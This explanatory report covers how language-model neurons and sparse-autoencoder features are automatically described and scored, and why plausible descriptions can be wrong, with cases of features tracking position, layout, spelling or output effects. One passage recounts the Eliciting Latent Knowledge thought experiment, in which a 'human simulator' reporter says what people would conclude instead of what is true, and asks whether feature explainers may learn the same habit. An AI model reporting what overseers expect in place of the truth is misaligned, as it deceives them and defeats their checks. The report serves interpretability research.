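# Test cases in which the obvious reading of a language-model feature is wrong

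## How features are explained, and how a wrong explanation can pass

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its inner workings come from training and are not written by hand, so the field of interpretability tries to find out what the parts of the trained network do. A network has far too many parts for people to study one at a time, so since 2023 researchers have had language models write the descriptions. A model is given the texts on which a part is most active and produces a phrase such as "days of the week". Many of these phrases are poor, and ordinary tests catch a good number of them. An error is harder to catch when the phrase is what a sensible reader would conclude from the texts but the part does something else.

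### Neurons, features and top examples

Neurons have been described in this way the longest. Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, and each layer contains a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one unit in the middle of an MLP that outputs a single number per token, called its activation. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains, the neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The residual stream is the running total that the layers pass along, and the model computes its prediction from the final total. A neuron therefore has an input side, the texts that make it active, and an output side, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and a description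 can be right about one side but wrong about the other.

Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and cited such "polysemantic" neurons as a reason to look for a better unit of analysis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer, provides such a unit, called a feature. Its encoder turns the model's activations at a token into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from the nonzero ones. Each entry in the list is a feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used several SAEs, including some for Google's Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features each. On average, between 30 and 66 of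 these features are active at a given token, depending on the layer.

Researchers in 2026 use both neurons and learned features, such as SAE features, and disagree about which are better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse an account of a model's computation as SAE features do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* looked at neuron poles, the positive and negative halves of a neuron's range. It estimated that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, though the estimate depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also observe that most tools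 still use learned features and few use neurons. A reply on LessWrong by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports measurements on 23 open models in which the number of neurons a model needs per token rises with its size. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. People explain neurons and learned features in the same way, so this report uses "feature" for either.

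The usual evidence about a feature is its top examples. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the feature's activation at every token, and keeps the excerpts with the highest values, often with the active tokens marked. The expected reading is what a person would think the feature responds to after reading twenty such excerpts.

### The explain-then-score loop

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, built the procedure that much later work adapts. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 excerpts and kept the 20 on which each neuron was most active. GPT-4, as the explainer, received tokens with their activations and wrote a short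 phrase to explain the neuron. In a separate role as the simulator, GPT-4 then received the phrase and some text without the activations, and guessed how active the neuron would be at each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

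A scorer is a model that uses a description of a feature to predict the feature's activity. In simulation scoring, the scorer guesses the activation on each token, and its guesses are correlated with the real activations. As a made-up example, suppose a feature has activations 0, 6, 9, 0, 0 on the five tokens of "The tight end caught it". Given the description "the tight end position in American football", the scorer guesses 0, 8, 8, 0, 0, for a correlation of 0.97. Given "catching a ball" instead, it might guess 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, for a correlation of about −0.40.

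Correlation was a substitute for something more exacting. In ablation scoring, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulator's guesses, let the model run on, and measured how far its predictions moved:

score = 1 − J(simulated, real) / J(mean, real)

J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over tokens. The numerator compares the model's normal next-token predictions with its predictions under the guessed activations, and the denominator compares them with its predictions when the neuron is held at its average. A score of 1 means that replacing the neuron's activations with the guesses doesn't change the output. The test takes a lot of compute, and the group mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. Ablation scoring also can't show whether a reader understands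 the neuron's effect, because the network itself produces that effect. A description that predicts the activations perfectly scores 1 whatever its reader thinks the effect is.

Paulo and colleagues note that an SAE feature is inactive nearly everywhere, so a description mostly has to predict whether the feature is active. In detection scoring, the scorer reads whole excerpts and says whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. Their example uses the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The scorer should answer yes for an excerpt about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In the answer key, an excerpt about a tackle and a guard is also a yes, but one about a defensive end is a no. Because all three are football positions, the scorer has to guess which of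 these excerpts activates the feature.

Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. The scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the right ones are marked. It should accept marks around "tight end" in the Gronkowski excerpt but reject marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on offensive line coaches, even though that sentence is about football. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, computes the score as the mean of how often the scorer accepts correct marks and how often it rejects incorrect ones, using 100 excerpts of each kind. If the scorer accepts 90 of the correct ones and rejects 80 of the incorrect ones, the description scores 0.85, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

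The three scores for one description can differ sharply. Paulo and colleagues report that the description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation for one feature. In fuzzing the scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked text, whereas in simulation it had to pick out which pieces of the link were active. Another feature's description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It fitted the tokens well enough but gave the scorer little information about the contexts. Such differences expose a description that works for the wrong reason only if the test includes excerpts on which that reason fails.

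### How an error stays out of sight

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show how easily a test can miss the excerpts on which an explanation fails. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. Bills and colleagues score an explanation on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so they fit the explanation, and only a random excerpt containing "2001" could expose the error. If a share n of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − n)⁵, or about 5n when n is small. For n = 0.1% that is about 0.5%, so in 199 tests out of 200 no random excerpt contains "2001" and the wrong explanation can get a perfect score.

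To look for failures, they then took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for texts that activated the neuron but did not fit the explanation. Precision was 0.64, meaning that the neuron did not activate on about a third of the sentences that fit its explanation. Recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the texts that activated the neuron did not fit its explanation. For example, a "days of the week" neuron did not respond to a sentence about Thursday but did respond to one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within the sample, the original scores had almost no correlation with the new ones (−0.1), but little correlation should be expected because all the original scores were between 0.8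 and 1.

SAE features make the difficulty worse because they are active less often. Paulo and colleagues note that most are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random inactive excerpt is unlikely to contain the word in question. EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that marked every "stop" as active could still achieve a high correlation, because the inactive excerpts would probably not include other uses of the word, such as "bus stop".

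A thought experiment from outside interpretability illustrates what may happen when training relies on tests like these. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. They want a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is actually happening in the vault. They train it on the answers people give after watching the video, using only scenes simple enough for people to judge correctly. Two different reporters would fit this training data perfectly. A direct translator puts what the prediction model has worked out into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If someone tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a theft, the direct translator answers that the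 diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. The training data contain no scene in which the tampering would deceive people, so both reporters have the same loss and the data do not favour the truthful one.

A feature explainer is in much the same position, with the top examples in place of the video. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tunes explainers on feature descriptions produced by an automatic procedure. Where those descriptions state what a reader would infer from the top examples, training rewards the explainer for inferring the same thing. EleutherAI found that language models' explanations resemble people's, which is reassuring only to the extent that people read the examples correctly. This doesn't prove that any explainer in use merely guesses what people expect, but it does mean that a high score on the usual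 tests is no evidence against that possibility.

### What makes a case counterintuitive

To get such evidence one needs features for which the expected reading is known to be false. A counterintuitive case has four parts, and an invented feature will serve to illustrate them:

- T, the evidence shown. Here it is twenty excerpts from recipes, with the feature active on "chop", "stir", "fold" and "bake".
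- h, the expected reading: "verbs for preparing food".
- f, the actual function: the feature is active on any verb that gives a command.
- D, a set of discriminating inputs, on which h and f predict different things. "They bake bread every morning" belongs to D, because h predicts activity on "bake" and f does not. So does "Press the red button twice", where the reverse holds for "Press".

Recipes contain many commands, so if the feature activates more strongly where commands are dense, recipes may well fill the top twenty places. A reader could then reasonably conclude that the feature is about food, because nothing in those twenty texts distinguishes food from commands.

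In symbols, h(x) = f(x) for every x in T, and h(x) ≠ f(x) for every x in D, so no score computed on T can be higher for f than for h. On a wider test of N excerpts, k of them from D, a scorer that applied both descriptions without error would get all N right with f and N − k right with h, a difference in accuracy of k/N. If two of 200 excerpts are from D, the difference is one percentage point, which the scorer's mistakes can easily hide. On D alone, accuracy would be 100% with f and 0% with h.

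Some tests are less demanding than they look. Tigges and colleagues had research agents write descriptions of neurons. Given these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages where a neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that made neurons more active than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These are strong results, and the descriptions may well be right, since the agents ran experiments instead of only reading top examples. But h would probably also pass these tests for the recipe feature. Random text contains few cooking verbs and few commands, so a judge using h could usually tell active passages from random ones. And a model trying to write text full of "verbs for preparing food" would probably write a recipe, which would include commands and activate the feature.

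f takes the most work to establish. It has to rest on something other than T, or it is just another guess from the same evidence. For natural features, that means running experiments. For artificial ones, such as the "neuron puzzles" of Bills and colleagues, whoever builds the feature knows f from the start.

### Three ways for h and f to part

The explanation of the recipe feature names the wrong input variable. Two properties of the text occur together throughout the top examples, and the reader attributes the feature's activity to the wrong one. With this kind of error, h tends both to predict activity where there is none and to miss activity where there is some. The error also persists at every level of activation, so a longer list of recipes would not help.

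In other cases, a description is right for the strongest activations but wrong for weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues had an explainer describe one SAE feature from its top examples, and it described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects one thing from another. With examples from the whole range of activations, the explainer also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. This broader description had a higher detection accuracy than the narrow one (0.93 against 0.74) and a higher fuzzing score (0.95 against 0.80). In such cases, D consists of texts with weaker activations.

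Weaker activations may not deserve this much attention. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. EleutherAI also notes that a feature's weak activations tend to be less related to what the feature represents. A description that holds only for the strongest activations may therefore cover most of what the feature contributes. In a fair test item, the activations in D should be strong enough to affect the model's output, so that the explainer isn't penalized for leaving out noise.

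A description may also predict every activation of a feature correctly and still mislead readers about its effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the description "active on full stops" fits both. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, written from the texts that activate it, does not mention John. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of those texts it was detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it considered only the words before the active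 token.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) distinguishes explanations of how the input affects a feature's activation from explanations of how the activation affects the output. For errors about the output, a discriminating input is a text together with an intervention, in which someone changes the feature's activation and observes the effect on the next token. Even a top example can then belong to D. Simulation, detection and fuzzing cannot reveal such an error because they compare only activations, and h and f agree on those.

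### Vague is not the same as wrong

All three errors require an h that makes a specific claim, which many poor descriptions don't. Paulo and colleagues quote one that begins "Tokens often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". It scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, where a random description gets about 0.51. Another explainer run, given the top examples of the same feature, produced a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both. Ordinary tests are therefore enough to show that the first description is poor, without a special collection of cases.

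Explanations are often vague because one sentence has to cover too much. When a neuron is active on several distinct patterns, its explanation tends to be general enough to include them all. *NeuronScope* (2026) gets higher correlation scores by separating the patterns and describing each. Ordinary language is also imprecise. Huang and colleagues point out that "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include the two end years, so an explanation may itself need explaining. Yet Atkinson and Feucht observe that many of the best-performing explanations are extremely vague.

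One can tell a vague description from a wrong one by asking several careful readers what it implies about a text from D. If they cannot agree, the description is vague. If they agree and the feature does the opposite, the description is wrong. "Verbs for preparing food" is clear, since everyone will expect the feature to be active on "They bake bread every morning". It is wrong because the feature is inactive there.

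### Why random features hide the difference

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a model's features are counterintuitive, and that an explainer correctly explains 80% of the features its method can handle. A faithful explainer, which finds out what features do, can handle all of them, so it gets 80 out of 100 random features right. An expectation-guesser, which always gives the reading people would expect, can be right only on the 90 features for which that reading is correct. It gets 80% of those right, or 72.

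The two explainers work in completely different ways, but their scores are only eight points apart, a gap that chance could produce in a sample of that size. In general, if a share p of features is counterintuitive and the success rate is q, the faithful explainer scores q and the guesser scores (1 − p)q, so the gap is pq. If only 2% of features are counterintuitive, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points, and a slightly better writing style or a more lenient scorer could put the guesser ahead. On the counterintuitive features alone, the faithful explainer still scores 80% and the guesser scores 0%.

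If a collection contained only cases in which the obvious reading is wrong, an explainer could learn to reject that reading without looking at the feature. Each case therefore needs a matched control, a feature whose top examples look much the same but whose obvious reading is correct. For the recipe feature, the control would be a feature that does respond to verbs for preparing food. An explainer that always rejects the obvious reading would get this control wrong.

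## Observed features that track position, layout or spelling

Every token has a position in the text, a place in the layout and a spelling, as well as a meaning. One of these often correlates with a topic in a corpus, and the top examples of a feature that tracks it can then all seem to be about that topic. Researchers have found such features in real models, usually while studying something else, so few of the published examples include everything a counterintuitive case needs. Several still need a discriminating input.

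### Neurons that follow position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the OPT models, an open family with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They were counting neurons that never activate when they noticed some that activate only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text is about. An inactive OPT neuron outputs exactly zero, so they could treat each neuron as on or off and ask how much its state depends on position. They ran the models on passages of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code, and computed the mutual information between state and position:

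I = (1/T) Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f)) ]

T is the number of positions, fₚ is the share of passages in which the neuron is active at position p, and f is the share of all tokens on which it is active. If position makes no difference, fₚ equals f at every position and I is 0. Voita and colleagues kept the neurons with I above 0.05. This cutoff misses some plainly positional neurons. For example, a neuron that is active on only the first five tokens of every passage scores about 0.02, because it is off so often that its state is easy to guess without knowing the position.

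They sorted the neurons that passed into four types:

- Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the position increases.
- Some neurons are always active over one stretch of positions and never active over another, usually on either side of a single dividing point.
- Some reach only one of these extremes. Such a neuron might never be active after a certain position but be active only sometimes before it.
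- The rest depend on position without being always or never active anywhere.

The number of positional neurons rises and then falls over roughly the first third of the layers, and does so again over the rest, where the patterns are weaker. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten strongly oscillatory neurons have nearly the same pattern, each shifted from the last, and all ten are needed to cover every position. Oscillatory neurons are the most common type of positional neuron in models below 6.7 billion parameters and are absent from the larger ones, which seem to encode position less precisely.

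Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model without the explicit code for absolute position that OPT adds to each token, and it still developed strong positional neurons, though no oscillatory ones. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, also found position neurons in GPT-2, mostly in the first three layers. These were among the 1–5% of neurons that recur across copies of the model trained from different random starting points.

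### What a cropped excerpt hides

An explainer usually sees only short excerpts from passages, each centered on the token with the highest activation, with perhaps ten tokens on either side. The peak is then the eleventh token of the excerpt whether it was the 300th token of the passage or the 1,300th, so no explainer, however capable, can recover its original position from the excerpt alone. Some information about position survives when the peak is near the start of a passage, because there are too few earlier tokens to fill the excerpt and it comes out short.

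The top examples for a neuron that is active between positions 400 and 600 are likely to be twenty snippets with unrelated content. A careful reader would give up or write something vague, so the neuron is not a counterintuitive case. It becomes one only if a certain kind of content tends to appear at those positions in the corpus.

A feature that tracks position can seem to track content because texts of the same kind often open in similar ways. Many news stories begin with a city and the name of an agency, so in a news corpus a neuron that is active on the first ten tokens could have top examples full of both. A reader would conclude that it detects datelines. One can test that reading by adding a few neutral paragraphs before an otherwise unchanged story. A dateline feature would stay active on the dateline, whereas the positional neuron would be active on the opening words of the new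 paragraphs. Printing each excerpt's position beside it would also help the explainer notice the positional pattern, and would take almost no effort.

### A filter for position

One can find candidates without reading any excerpts, by asking what share of the variance in a feature's activation its position explains:

share = Var(E[a|p]) / Var(a)

Here a is the activation, p is the position, and E[a|p] is the average activation at position p over many passages. The share is the variance of these averages over all tokens, divided by the variance of the activations themselves. It is 0 if the average is the same at every position and 1 if the position fixes the activation completely. For example, if passages are 100 tokens long and a feature has an activation of 1 on the first token and 0 elsewhere, its share is 1. If it is active on the first token of only half the passages, its share is about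 0.50, because knowing that a token comes first does not settle whether the feature is active on it. Gurnee and colleagues used a closely related measure, the proportion by which a neuron's variance falls once some property of the token is known.

The filter uses the size of each activation, so it also works for neurons that are never exactly zero. It can detect oscillatory neurons, which an ordinary correlation would miss, because it does not require the activation to rise or fall steadily with position. It needs many passages, because with few the averages differ by chance. A feature that does not depend on position has an expected share of roughly one divided by the number of passages, which is 0.1 for ten passages and 0.0002 for 5,000.

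A high share doesn't prove that a feature tracks position, because a feature for datelines would also have one, since datelines come at the start. Voita and colleagues could largely rule out content as the explanation for their strongest neurons because the patterns were the same in encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. Starting each passage at a random point in a document also helps, because no kind of content is then tied to a particular position.

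A low share may also be misleading, because a feature can track position relative to the start of a sentence or line, which can fall anywhere in a passage. For such a feature, p has to be the distance from the last full stop or line break.

### Sentences, paragraphs and lines

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether "dense" SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, those active on more than 10% of tokens, track position. Using 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, they measured how far the model's activations pointed along each feature's decoder direction. They then computed the rank correlation between this number and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the passage. They counted a feature as tracking sentences, paragraphs or the whole context, respectively, if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

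Features that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10 of the model's 26, and those that track the whole context occur throughout. Sun and colleagues chart the number in each layer but give no totals. Their cutoff, a rank correlation of 0.4, is fairly lenient because distance then accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks. They also calculated the correlation using the feature's decoder direction rather than its activation, which is zero below a threshold. Anyone using one of these features as a test item should first check its activations.

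In layer 5, feature 4341 is active at the beginnings of sentences, feature 8680 is active at the beginnings of paragraphs, and feature 697 tracks the distance from the start of the passage. Feature 4341 is also strongly active on topic sentences, so a reader who saw only its strongest examples might well label it "sentences that introduce a subject". One could test that label with a sentence from the middle of a paragraph that introduces no new subject, such as "It was still raining." The feature should be active on "It" if it tracks sentence beginnings, but not if it tracks topic sentences.

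Sun and colleagues tested feature 8680 by inserting extra line breaks that did not begin a new paragraph, and the feature did not respond to them. "The first token after a line break" would therefore also be wrong, even though it is about layout and fits ordinary text. Full stops and line breaks tend to occur together, so many features correlate with both, and without edits like these it is hard to tell features that track sentences from features that track paragraphs.

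Dense features can get very specific descriptions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) lists a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on 96.67% of tokens, yet its automatic label is about climate change and its impacts. The paper does not establish what the feature tracks, but it can hardly be climate change, and position is one possibility to check.

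*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different filter, based on entropy (a measure of variety), to find features that are active on many different tokens but at few positions. One such feature, number 2909, is active on "Every", on "Deb" in "Debbie", on "Fred" in "Frederick" and on "Buy". The entropy of its tokens is 6.32 bits, as varied as 80 equally common tokens, compared with 1.45 bits for a feature that is mostly active on full stops and line breaks. The paper describes feature 2909 as active at the beginnings of sentences. But if "position" means position in the passage, the low variety of positions suggests that the feature is active at the beginning of the whole text, because sentences can begin anywhere in a passage. Testing the feature on a passage of two sentences would show which reading is right.

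None of these published examples has top examples that agree on one clear but wrong topic, so an invented feature will have to show how layout can produce that. Suppose a feature is active on the first token after every line break, and slightly more so where lines are short. The corpus consists of recipes whose ingredient lists put the name first:

Butter, 50 g
Flour, 200 g
Eggs, 2

The twenty top examples could all come from such lists, with the feature active on "Butter", "Flour" and "Eggs". Almost any reader would describe the feature as "names of ingredients". If the software that prepares the excerpts replaces line breaks with spaces, an explainer would have no evidence for any other reading. This kind of error falls under "Missed Syntax" in one manual audit of feature descriptions.

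The most informative test keeps the words and changes the layout. The same list printed on a single line still contains three ingredients, but the feature would be active only on "Butter". A railway timetable whose lines begin with "Leeds" and "York" tests the reverse case, because it has line breaks but no ingredients. The variance filter would give this feature a share near 0 for position in the passage and a high share for distance from the last line break. The matched control would be a feature that does respond to ingredients.

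### Spelling and parts of words

Many features need very little context. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that a single token is enough to activate 76% of the features in one SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. Voita and colleagues counted 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that detect between one and five particular tokens. Most of these neurons also suppress the tokens they detect. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather", and in those cases the obvious reading is right. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that track spelling rather than meaning. Each responds to one letter of the alphabet and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.

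Ronge and colleagues give the clearest example of a reader mistaking spelling for meaning. They used public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Feature 30028 in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but in a paragraph they wrote about coffee shops and coffins, it was active on "coff" in both kinds of word. They also steered the model by changing the feature's activation while the model wrote. Given the start of a sentence about five people at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when the feature was set to a strongly negative value. Both results are consistent with a feature that tracks the letters "coff", since "coffin" contains them but doesn't refer to coffee. A further test would be "espresso", which refers to coffee without containing those letters.

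Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and don't report how often such errors occur. They also don't compare how strongly the feature activates on "coffin" and on "coffee". If it activates much more weakly on "coffin", the label is right for the strongest activations and wrong only for weaker ones. The labelling procedure can also capture this pattern, as it did for a feature in layer 1 labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", whose top examples presumably included both words.

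Feature 9463 in layer 18 has a similar label and could serve as a matched control. Ronge and colleagues found that it is also active on coffee terms in German and Japanese text. Neither "Kaffee" nor the Japanese word contains "coff", so that spelling cannot explain the activity there.

Their other examples are less clear-cut. A feature labeled as being about Morocco is also active on "morsel" and "morals", and turning it up made the model write repeatedly about the morning. But when the prompt asked for a country in North Africa, turning it up changed the model's answer from Algeria to Morocco. The feature is also active on some tokens that contain only "or". The letters "mor" explain more of this behavior than the country does, but not all of it. The feature may combine several things.

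Sometimes a description picks one sense of a word when the feature responds to the word in any sense. The label of feature 14711 in layer 18 mentions "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but the feature activates just as readily on the exposure of a photograph. Feature 7546 in the same layer is labeled as being about drinks such as wine and coffee, but it depends mainly on the phrase before the drink. It is active after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", and inactive on "coffee" alone. The activity in "cup of poison" is weak evidence against the label, since a poison that someone drinks is arguably a drink, but the inactivity on "coffee" is much stronger evidence.

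A feature can also relate to the spelling of a word that has not appeared yet. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 114 features that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. They counted a feature if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or of the 100 it suppresses most, begin with the same character. Of the 114, 21 are dense, which is 20% of all dense features in the layer. For one of them, 98 of the 100 tokens begin with R.

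The top examples for a feature that affects words beginning with R show the text before those words, so a reader has little reason to think of letters. If the examples were sentences about capital cities, the reader would label the feature "capitals". Testing the feature on "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of France is" would distinguish the two readings, because only the first leads to a word beginning with R, "Rome". Sun and colleagues identified these features from their output weights, so the contexts that activate each one would still need measuring.

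### The first token

The first token of a passage needs separate treatment because its activations can be very large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the norm of the residual stream is generally more than ten times larger at this token than at other positions. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, attend to this token when no other token is relevant. The large values come from early layers and may depend very little on which word the token is.

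Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in each model's activations lies along the single direction in which they vary most. In GPT-2 the share is 97%, but only 4% without the first position. Leaving out that position lowers the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stays above 99%. The large values in those last two models are therefore not confined to the first token.

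One test of what this direction carries is to replace each token's value along it with the average value for that position, which removes everything except position. Llama's loss stayed at 2.600 after this change, but rose to 4.610 with one overall average for all positions. GPT-2's loss was 3.929 normally, 3.933 with the average for each position, and 4.728 with the overall average. In these two models, the direction therefore matters a great deal and carries almost nothing but position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the average for each position raised the loss from 2.578 to 4.437, so there the direction carries something else as well.

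An SAE has to rebuild this direction from its features and can do so in many ways. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rises when they set the feature to zero. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start. Anyone who picks the top-ranked features to explain will therefore include many that exist mainly to rebuild the outlier direction.

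To test whether explainers can describe such features, Delisle and Tan took the 100 most important features and 100 random ones from each of eight models. They used a form of detection scoring, with one language model as the explainer and another as the scorer. The score is the probability that the scorer rates an active excerpt above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Qwen explains: important / random features | Mistral explains: important / random features |
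|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 / 0.753 | 0.665 / 0.714 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 / 0.773 | 0.669 / 0.734 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 / 0.789 | 0.586 / 0.764 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 / 0.819 | 0.831 / 0.783 |

With Qwen as the explainer, the descriptions of GPT-2's important features scored no better than guessing. The score rose to 0.727 when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, which supports their view that the outlier caused the low score. But the gap in GPT-2 was small with Mistral as the explainer, and Llama showed no gap, although its outlier is also confined to the first position. Removing the dominant direction lowered Llama's score from 0.835 to 0.742, so the features tied to that direction seem to have been easy to describe.

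Cropping may account for the difference. Each excerpt contained the active token and up to 32 tokens before it, so an excerpt for the first token contains only that token. In Llama, this is a special marker that opens every text, and the explainer can identify it from the excerpt. GPT-2 has no such marker by default, so the explainer receives one ordinary word, which suggests a topic. Delisle and Tan did not test this explanation. Their low scores also do not distinguish wrong descriptions from vague ones, and a scorer may be less likely to answer yes for a one-word excerpt, whatever the description.

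Some features peak on the opening marker but also respond to a genuine topic. Ronge and colleagues list one in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B with a label about weight loss and body shaping. Its highest activation, 100.5, is on the marker, yet steering with it made the model write about the labelled topic. The label omits the peak but may be right about the rest. The variance filter would misjudge such a feature. If a feature has an activation of 100 on the first token of every 128-token passage, and of 5 on a random 1% of the other tokens, position explains 99.7% of its variance. Without the first token, position explains almost none, so one should compute the share with and without that token.

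In a model without a start-of-text token, a feature that activates only on the first token could be mistaken for a topical one. In a corpus of encyclopedia articles, its top examples would be the opening words, many of them names, and a reader might label it "people and places". Adding another sentence to the start of one of these articles would test this label. If the feature stops activating on the name and activates on the new first word instead, it was tracking position.

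## Observed features whose effect on the output contradicts their examples

The top examples of OpenAI's full-stop neuron fit a signal for a capital letter and a count of sentences equally well, so they don't show how it affects the output. Other neurons are a bigger problem because their examples suggest the opposite of their actual effect on the next token.

### Reading an effect from the weights

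A transformer ends with the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final residual stream gives each token a score, called a logit, and a token with a higher logit is more probable. A neuron adds a multiple of a fixed output vector w_out to the residual stream, so the same multiplication gives its direct effect on the logits:

z = W_U w_out

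Here z contains one number per token. A neuron with activation a changes the logit of token t by roughly a · zₜ. When a is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest values in z and suppresses those with the lowest. Researchers call this calculation vocabulary projection, and it requires no text. For an SAE feature, the decoder direction replaces w_out. The result is approximate because the model rescales the residual stream before the last multiplication and because later layers can respond to what the neuron added.

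If the full-stop neuron promoted tokens such as "The", "He" and "In", that would support the capital-letter reading. A sentence counter would probably promote tokens with no pattern, since later layers would have to use the count before it affected any word. But the lack of a pattern would not show that the neuron counts sentences.

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and its medium-sized version has 98,304 neurons, so nobody can read every list. Gurnee and colleagues instead sorted neurons by the shape of the distribution of z, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ:

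skew = mean of ((z − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = mean of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴

A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is high when a neuron affects a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all, and the sign of the skew then shows whether the neuron raises or lowers the logits of those few tokens. Suppose a neuron lowers the logits of 250 out of 50,000 tokens by 1 and leaves the others alone. Its kurtosis is about 198 and its skew about −14. If it raised those logits by 1 instead, the kurtosis would be the same and the skew would be about +14.

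Gurnee and colleagues classify neurons by the distribution of their effects across the vocabulary. High kurtosis marks a prediction neuron if the skew is positive and a suppression neuron if it is negative. They also describe partition neurons, which raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, for example separating tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. Kurtosis is a poor way to find these neurons, since one that raised half of all tokens and lowered the other half equally would have a kurtosis of only 1. They are identified by high variance instead.

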